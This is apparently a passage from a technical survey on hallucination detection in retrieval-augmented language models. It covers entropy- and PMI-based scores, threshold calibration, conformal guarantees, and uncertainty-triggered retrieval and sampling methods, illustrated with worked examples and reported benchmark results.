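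A model can predict a token such as "the" without the documents, but it usually needs them to predict a name. TPA therefore averages the contributions separately for each part of speech, such as nouns, numerals and prepositions, which gives 126 measures per answer, and trains a classifier on them. On RAGTruth, the AUROC ranged from 0.79 for Llama-2-7B to 0.91 for Mistral-7B. In the Llama-2 models, a small contribution from the documents to nouns suggested hallucination, as expected. Other signals varied between models. For example, a large contribution from the final rescaling step to numerals suggested hallucination in Llama-2-7B but a faithful answer in Llama-2-13B, so each model needs its own labelled training data. Lu and colleagues also assume that the documents are relevant and correct.

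Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts*, use a quantity called "contextual entropy", which has little to do with the entropy of a prediction given its context. It concerns one candidate token and asks where in the prompt that token is active. For each position $i$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens, the method converts an intermediate hidden state into probabilities over the vocabulary and reads off the value $s_i(v)$ for the candidate $v$. It then normalises these values over positions and takes the entropy:

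$$a_i(v) = \frac{e^{s_i(v)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j(v)}}, \qquad E(v) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(v)\ln a_i(v)$$

Contextual entropy is a sum over positions in the prompt, while token entropy is a sum over possible next tokens. A low contextual entropy means the candidate is active at a few positions, as "Apple" might be at the words "Beats Music" in a sentence about who owns that company. The scales also differ. In a prompt of ten tokens, a candidate with a value of 1 at one position and 0 elsewhere has a contextual entropy of 2.23 nats, just below the maximum of 2.30.

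Chen and colleagues found that contextual entropy distinguished true from false answers in Llama-2-chat-7B with an AUROC of up to 0.76, and they used it to steer the model towards tokens with low contextual entropy. They asked the questions without providing documents and counted an answer as a hallucination if it conflicted with world knowledge. The result therefore doesn't show whether contextual entropy can detect text that isn't supported by a context.

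### Dependence is not support

Even a perfect measure of a document's influence would not measure support. Suppose the misprinted Eiffel Tower brochure also lists tickets at €30 for adults and €15 for children. A model that already knows the tower well might assign probabilities like these to the last word of each sentence:

| Sentence | With the brochure | Without it | PMI | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
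| The tower opened in 1899. | 0.90 | 0.001 | 6.80 | Yes |
| An adult ticket costs €15. | 0.70 | 0.02 | 3.56 | No |
| The tower stands in Paris. | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | Yes |
| The tower's builder was Eiffel. | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 | No |

The ticket price the model gives depends heavily on the brochure, even though the model misread it. The wrong ultrasound advice in RAGTruth is probably a real example of this error. A document that mentions a subject can also lead the model to generate related information that the document doesn't contain.

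The brochure supports the location, but the model would have written "Paris" without it. Since no probability can exceed 1, PMI can't exceed the token's surprisal without the document, $-\ln q_t(y_t)$. For "Paris" this limit is 0.02 nats, however clearly the brochure names the city. PMI therefore can't distinguish this sentence from the one about the builder, which the brochure doesn't support.

Such cases probably become more common as models learn more. Du and colleagues found that context had less effect on answers about people and places that appeared often in the training data, although the correlation was weak (−0.23). A detector that treats low PMI as a sign of missing support could therefore raise more false alarms on a more knowledgeable model, even if the model's answers followed the documents just as closely.

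PMI is more useful for tracing where a claim came from than for flagging unsupported ones. If a token is likely with the document and unlikely without it, the model almost certainly relied on the document, and a reader only has to check that the model read it correctly. If the token is unlikely both times, its surprisal with the document is already a warning, and comparing it with the surprisal without the document adds little. If the token is likely both times, the comparison doesn't show whether the document supports it. A clearly negative PMI can reveal a conflict between the document and what the model would otherwise predict. For example, a model might give the true opening year, 1889, a probability of 0.95 without the brochure and 0.6 with it, for a PMI of −0.46. Entropy would probably rise too, but it wouldn't show that the brochure counts against 1889.

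Comparing predictions with and without the document doesn't show whether the document is right. The misprinted 1899, for example, has the highest PMI in the table. A fact-checking model that reads both the document and the claim tests support more directly than any measure of influence does. Soudani and colleagues used such a model to correct their scores.

When a prompt contains several documents, removing them one at a time can show which ones affected the output. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, define a document's influence as the KL divergence that results from removing it. Their software didn't provide token probabilities, so they had the model answer again without each document and measured how much the words and citations changed. When they asked whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, one document that the model cited had little influence,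 while seven that it didn't cite changed the output. Faizan and Alharthi point out that a document can have influence even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged, because the probabilities can shift without changing which token is most likely. The test can also fail when two documents contain the same fact. The model can find the fact in either one, so removing each in turn may change nothing even though both support the answer.

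## Setting a threshold and acting on the score

An average token entropy of 0.8 nats might be a warning sign in one system and normal in another. The right threshold depends on the model, its vocabulary, the length of its answers, how often it makes errors and how harmful each kind of error is. Developers therefore have to choose a threshold using labelled answers from their own system. They also have to decide whether the system should respond to a score above it by withholding the answer, having it checked, retrieving more documents or sampling more cautiously.

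### Defining and labelling the error

Setting a threshold starts with defining the error, because a threshold that catches false answers may miss unsupported ones. Villani and colleagues keep the definition separate from the detector. An "oracle", which can be a human expert or another model, labels the calibration answers by whatever definition the application needs, and the detector tries to reproduce those labels. The definition also has to cover cases such as refusals, because how they are labelled could determine whether a detector does well or badly. If a model replies "I don't know", *CrossHallu* counts the reply as not hallucinated, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, counts it as a hallucination.

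The next step is to label a random sample of answers from the intended use, produced with the same model, prompts and search system for the same kind of user. Errors are usually rare, so the sample has to be fairly large. If 5% of answers are unsupported, 200 labelled answers contain about ten unsupported ones. A detector that catches seven of those ten might catch from 35% to 93% of unsupported answers in the long run. With 2,000 labelled answers and 70 catches out of 100, the range narrows to about 60–79%.

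One part of the sample is for choosing the threshold, and the other is for measuring how well it works. A threshold chosen for doing best on certain answers will usually perform better on those answers than on new ones. The same applies to every other choice, such as whether to use the mean or the maximum entropy.

### Base rates and costs

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are unsupported. A detector catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

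| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 190 | 225 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 760 | 775 |

Only 35 of the 225 flags (16%) are correct. The detector is still useful, because 1.9% of the answers it doesn't flag are unsupported, compared with 5% of all answers.

AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on the proportion of unsupported answers. If 500 of the 1,000 answers were unsupported, the same detector would raise 450 flags, of which 350 (78%) would be correct, and its AUROC would be unchanged.

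The detector in this example is also better than most of those in earlier sections. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, it has an AUROC of about 0.83. The median AUROC for average token entropy in the eighty tests by Villani and colleagues was about 0.65. Under the same assumption, a detector at that level that wrongly flags 20% of the supported answers catches only 38% of the unsupported ones. In this example, 19 of its 209 flags, or 9%, would be correct.

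Other summary measures can mislead when errors are very common. On one set of Arabic questions in *CrossHallu*, a detector for the model Phi-4-mini had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97.8% but an AUROC of 0.57, close to chance. Nearly all the model's answers were hallucinations, so flagging every answer would have given about the same F1.

The best threshold depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose a reviewer charges $2 to check an answer and always finds any error in it. The table gives the total cost for the 1,000 answers, including the cost of errors in answers the reviewer didn't check.

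| Cost of a missed error | Check nothing | Check the flagged answers | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $500 | $600 | $2,000 |
| $50 | $2,500 | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| $200 | $10,000 | $3,450 | $2,000 |

At this threshold, the detector is worth using only in the middle row. A check saves money on average if the probability that the answer is unsupported is higher than the cost of the check divided by the cost of a missed error. That ratio is 20% when a missed error costs $10, and even the flagged answers are unsupported less often than that. When a missed error costs $200, the ratio is 1%, and even the unflagged answers exceed it. To apply this rule, one can group the labelled answers by score, calculate the unsupported share in each group, and set the threshold where that share passes the ratio.

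### Word overlap and answer length

Bad labels can make a detector look better than it is. Many studies label answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and count anything below 0.3 as a hallucination. If the reference is one word and an $n$-word answer contains it, the score is $2/(n+1)$. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29 against the reference "Canberra", so this correct answer counts as a hallucination. Long answers tend to score below 0.3 whether they are right or wrong, so a detector that only responds to length appears to detect hallucinations.

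To measure the effect, *The Illusion of Progress* compared two sets of labels for the same answers, one from ROUGE-L and one from GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge of correctness. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered about 11,600 questions from memory, so the results concern false answers and not unsupported ones. These are the average AUROC values over three question sets:

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
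|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy, ten samples | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore (consistency of hidden states) | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

Word overlap inflated every detector's performance on Mistral but understated entropy's performance on Llama. Perplexity had the largest drop in AUROC, from 0.852 to 0.584, with Mistral on Google searches. The paper's figure of 45.9% for this drop is the difference divided by the lower value; divided by the higher value, it is 31%. Since an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, the detector lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over chance.

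Three people also labelled 200 of the answers. Their labels had an agreement score of 0.72 with the judge and only 0.14 with ROUGE-L. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so ROUGE-L probably agrees better with human labels on typical answers.

Answer length was a competitive baseline under the judge's labels. When the prompt included five example answers, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.693 on Mistral, higher than length-normalised entropy (0.659) but lower than semantic entropy (0.732). On Llama, length had 0.671 and the two entropies had 0.759 and 0.773. Some of the signal from length may come from refusals, which count as hallucinations here and are usually longer than a one-word answer. Length alone was a much weaker signal in the tests by Villani and colleagues. Because this baseline varies so much, it makes sense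 to measure length and surprisal on the labelled sample first, and to use a more complicated score only if it does clearly better.

### Another language or subject

A threshold chosen on English questions may not work on Arabic ones. *CrossHallu* tested how well detectors transfer between three question sets: TruthfulQA, which has English questions that invite common misconceptions; an Arabic translation of it; and HalluScore, a separate Arabic set. For each of six language models, it trained a small neural network on the model's hidden states, attention and token probabilities from one set, then tested the network on the same set or another. The table gives AUROC values averaged over the six models.

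| Trained on | Tested on | Probabilities only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| English | Arabic translation | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Arabic translation | Arabic translation | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Arabic translation | English | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Arabic translation | HalluScore | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore | HalluScore | 0.57 | 0.68 |

On average, changing the language hurt detection more than changing the questions, but the effect varied widely between models. Phi-4-mini's detector did as well on Arabic after training on English (0.78) as after training on Arabic. For Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, the detector trained on English scored 0.43 on Arabic, which is worse than guessing.

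The experiment is only indirect evidence about token entropy. Its probability features come from the highest and lowest token probabilities at each step. The feature called entropy measures how evenly the highest probabilities are spread over the answer, and the experiment did not test that feature alone.

The researchers rescaled the features separately for each language before testing, because token probabilities were systematically lower in Arabic. A fixed entropy threshold doesn't correct for this difference. If every Arabic answer had half a nat more entropy than a comparable English one, a threshold set on English answers would flag far too many Arabic answers, even though the AUROC within each language would be unchanged.

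### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Suppose a team wants to miss at most 10% of unsupported answers and has 99 labelled examples of them. It sorts their scores, puts the threshold at the tenth lowest, and flags every answer with that score or a higher one. If the next unsupported answer comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses it only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, so the probability of a miss is 10%. In general, with $n$ unsupported examples and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where

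$$k = \lfloor \alpha (n+1) \rfloor$$

The guarantee holds for any score, and unlike the error bounds for the Calibrated Entropy Score, it doesn't assume that token entropies are independent. However, it limits only misses, not false alarms. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.65 and the bell curves from before, catching 90% of unsupported answers means also flagging 77% of supported ones. The guarantee is also an average over all unsupported answers, so the detector might miss 2% of those about company accounts and 40% of those about tax law.

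The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that the labelled examples and the new answer were equally likely to have come in any order. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. For example, a team might calibrate its detector on questions about obscure company filings before users start asking about famous landmarks. Unsupported text about landmarks may well have lower entropy, so the detector could miss far more than 10% of it. Some conformal methods reweight the old examples to resemble the new ones, but they require a good estimate of how the two populations differ.

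A threshold needs monitoring after it goes into use. Tracking the distribution of scores requires no labels and can reveal a change in the model, the prompts or the users. But the error rate can change while the scores look the same, so someone also has to keep labelling a small random sample of answers. The sample must include unflagged answers, because they contain the errors that the threshold missed. Each new version of the model needs a new calibration, especially since post-training often lowers entropy.

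### Withholding or checking an answer

The simplest response to a high score is to abstain and tell the user that the system couldn't find a reliable answer. In the base-rate example, users would receive 775 of the 1,000 answers, and 1.9% of these would be unsupported. The system would also withhold 190 supported answers. Withholding that many may be acceptable for questions about drug doses but probably not for an ordinary search tool. Abstaining also doesn't prevent confident errors, because the 15 unsupported answers that still reach users have low scores. In a long answer, the system could withhold only the doubtful claims.

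Sending flagged answers to a checker preserves more of the supported ones. Suppose a fact-checking model reads the document and each answer, catches 90% of unsupported answers and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the entropy score.

| | Checks needed | Unsupported answers caught | Supported answers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker on flagged answers only | 225 | 31 or 32 | 19 |
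| Checker on all answers | 1,000 | 45 | 95 |

Filtering by entropy first avoids more than three-quarters of the checks and prevents most of the wrong rejections, but it also lets through about 13 more unsupported answers because they are never checked. The filter is therefore most useful when checks are expensive. A small model trained to compare claims with a source may be cheap enough to run on every answer.

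Human review is expensive, since checking 225 flagged answers at three minutes each takes more than 11 hours. About five of every six flagged answers would be fine, so reviewers might start to approve them without reading carefully. Showing reviewers the uncertain words and the relevant passage could make the checks faster.

### Retrieving more documents

High uncertainty can also trigger a search. One of the earliest methods to do this is FLARE, from *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023). The model drafts its next sentence, and if the draft contains low-probability tokens, the system uses the draft to search for documents and the model writes the sentence again. *DRAGIN* (2024) decides when to search by combining a token's entropy with its importance to the text. It chooses the search words using attention scores, so it doesn't work with APIs that don't provide them.

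Both methods can react too late. Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, inspected 100 examples and found that in 33% of them DRAGIN retrieved only after the model had written something wrong. Their method, ETC, looks for sudden changes in entropy instead of high values. It computes the second difference of three consecutive token entropies:

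$$\Delta^2 H_t = H_{t+2} - 2H_{t+1} + H_t$$

If the entropies are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 nats, entropy rises by 0.1 and then by 0.6, so the second difference is 0.5. ETC averages this with the previous value, giving less weight to outliers, and retrieves documents if the absolute value of the result passes a threshold. A sharp fall in entropy can therefore also trigger retrieval.

ETC reduced the share of late retrievals to 22%. Averaged over models and question sets, it retrieved 1.29 times per question, compared with 1.59 for FLARE and 3.31 for DRAGIN. With Llama-3-8B, its average score over four sets of questions was 0.420. A single search before answering scored 0.375, which was also better than DRAGIN (0.320) and FLARE (0.295). Li and colleagues classified 79% of ETC's retrievals and 95% of DRAGIN's as redundant, meaning that the model could have answered correctly without them. But the models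 they tested got fewer than a fifth of these questions exactly right without retrieval, so the figures probably include searches that failed to improve the answer.

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested these triggers on a different model family, OLMo-2, and got much worse results. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers to the multi-step questions in HotpotQA.

| Retrieval | 7B model | 13B model | 32B model |
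|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 24.4 | 22.0 |
| Once, before answering | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.5 |
| FLARE | 20.3 | 15.3 | 28.3 |
| DRAGIN | 17.5 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| ETC | 25.1 | 29.3 | 30.8 |
| QuCo-RAG | 35.3 | 35.0 | 41.6 |

DRAGIN did worse than answering without retrieval at all three model sizes, and ETC beat a single search only with the largest model. On biomedical questions from PubMedQA, DRAGIN had the same accuracy as answering without retrieval (55.2%), and ETC had 55.0%. FLARE reached 63.4%, but used 517 tokens per question, compared with 40 without retrieval.

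Badly placed thresholds may explain some of this, because a method that rarely retrieves can't gain much from retrieval. ETC retrieved only 0.25 times per PubMedQA question in this experiment, but 1.75 times in the one by Li and colleagues, who used a different model.

QuCo-RAG decides when to search by counting how often names occur in OLMo-2's training data, which contains about 4 trillion tokens, rather than by measuring the model's uncertainty. If the names in a question occur fewer than 1,000 times on average, it searches before the model answers. After the model writes each sentence, a small model extracts the claims, such as who directed a film. If the two names in a claim never occur within the same 1,000 tokens of training data, QuCo-RAG searches and has the model rewrite the sentence. In one example, DRAGIN measured little uncertainty in an incorrect director's name, Mario Camerini,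 but a lot in "II", which the model had copied from the question.

QuCo-RAG also improved other models whose training data isn't public. With it, GPT-5-chat correctly answered 59.7% of the questions in another multi-step set, compared with 51.0% after a single search. But the comparison with entropy methods doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger, because QuCo-RAG also writes different search queries. Its counts also don't measure whether a document supports a claim. For example, "Eiffel Tower" and the wrong year, "1899", almost certainly occur close together somewhere in the training data.

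The results for rare names are evidence against the idea that models are uncertain about obscure facts. On questions whose names occurred at most ten times in the training data, DRAGIN and FLARE triggered searches but did about as well as no retrieval. QuCo-RAG gained 10 to 17 percentage points. The uncertainty-based methods worked better for names with 11 to 1,000 occurrences, perhaps because the model had partly learned those facts.

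Some newer systems decide earlier whether to retrieve. *L-RAG* (2026) starts with a summary in the prompt and retrieves more text if the mean entropy of the first few tokens passes a threshold, much like the routing system by Olufadewa and colleagues. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) has the model answer without documents first and searches only if the probabilities of that answer indicate high uncertainty. Raising the threshold lets more questions skip the search, but the answers given without retrieval become steadily less accurate. Such a system also uses compute on drafts it discards.

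*Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes a way to shorten the wait for a search. A small network uses the model's internal states to predict whether token entropy will cross the threshold within the next few tokens. The search can then start while the model is writing, though the decision to search still depends on entropy.

### Narrowing the sampling

A system can also use uncertainty to change how the model picks its next word. The search by Xiao and Wang penalised uncertain words, and the decoder by van der Poel and colleagues switched to PMI when entropy was high. A simpler option is to exclude unlikely tokens when the model seems uncertain. Nucleus sampling already excludes them, using a fixed limit $p$ on the total probability of the tokens it keeps. A low limit excludes many wrong names but makes the text repetitive at points where many continuations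 are fine.

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *REAL Sampling*, adjust the limit at each token. They start from the observation that larger models in the same family tend to have lower entropy. If a question has one right answer, entropy should keep falling as models grow and learn it. At the start of a sentence, where many words are acceptable, it should level off at a higher value. Extrapolating the curve to an infinitely large model gives the *asymptotic entropy*, an estimate of the entropy the text should have. The amount by which the actual model exceeds it is the *residual entropy*, and this sets the limit:

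$$p_t = \exp\left(-\frac{H_t - H_t^{\infty}}{T}\right)$$

Here $H_t^{\infty}$ is the asymptotic entropy, and $T$ controls how strict the method is. Suppose a model has an entropy of 2.0 nats both when it names a film's screenwriter and when it starts a new sentence. If the asymptotic entropies are 0.3 and 1.9, then with $T = 2$ the limits are 0.43 for the name and 0.95 for the new sentence. A method that used only entropy would treat the two cases the same. This method in effect separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by comparing models of different sizes, rather than models of the same size as an ensemble does.

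Running a family of models at every token would be slow, so Chang and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters to predict how entropy changes with model size. They trained it on the entropies of seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Generation with the small model took about 11% longer. The small model can't supply the number of screenwriters a film had, but it can predict that entropy will usually be low in the middle of a name and high at the start of a clause.

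They also prove that with $T = 1$ the limit excludes every wrong token if the residual entropy is exact and the model ranks all the correct tokens first, with the right relative probabilities. A larger $T$ loosens the bound. If the correct tokens hold half the probability, the limit can be as high as 0.71 with $T = 2$, the value they used in their human evaluation.

In that evaluation, people compared Pythia 6.9B's continuations of 100 factual sentences. They judged REAL sampling more factual than nucleus sampling in 26% of comparisons and less factual in 20.5%, not a significant difference. They significantly preferred its overall quality, by 29.5% to 17%. Combining REAL sampling with contrastive decoding, which favours tokens to which a large model gives a higher probability than a small one does, significantly improved factuality, by 35.5% to 21.5%. In automatic tests, REAL sampling worked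 better than setting the limit from the model's own entropy, so estimating how much entropy is appropriate does seem to help.

These experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and measured whether claims were true. The method would need changes before it could help a model stay faithful to a document. During generation, the small model receives only the last 40 tokens, so it usually can't detect whether a document earlier in the prompt determines the next word. Narrowing the sampling also can't correct an error when the most likely token is wrong, because that token always remains available.
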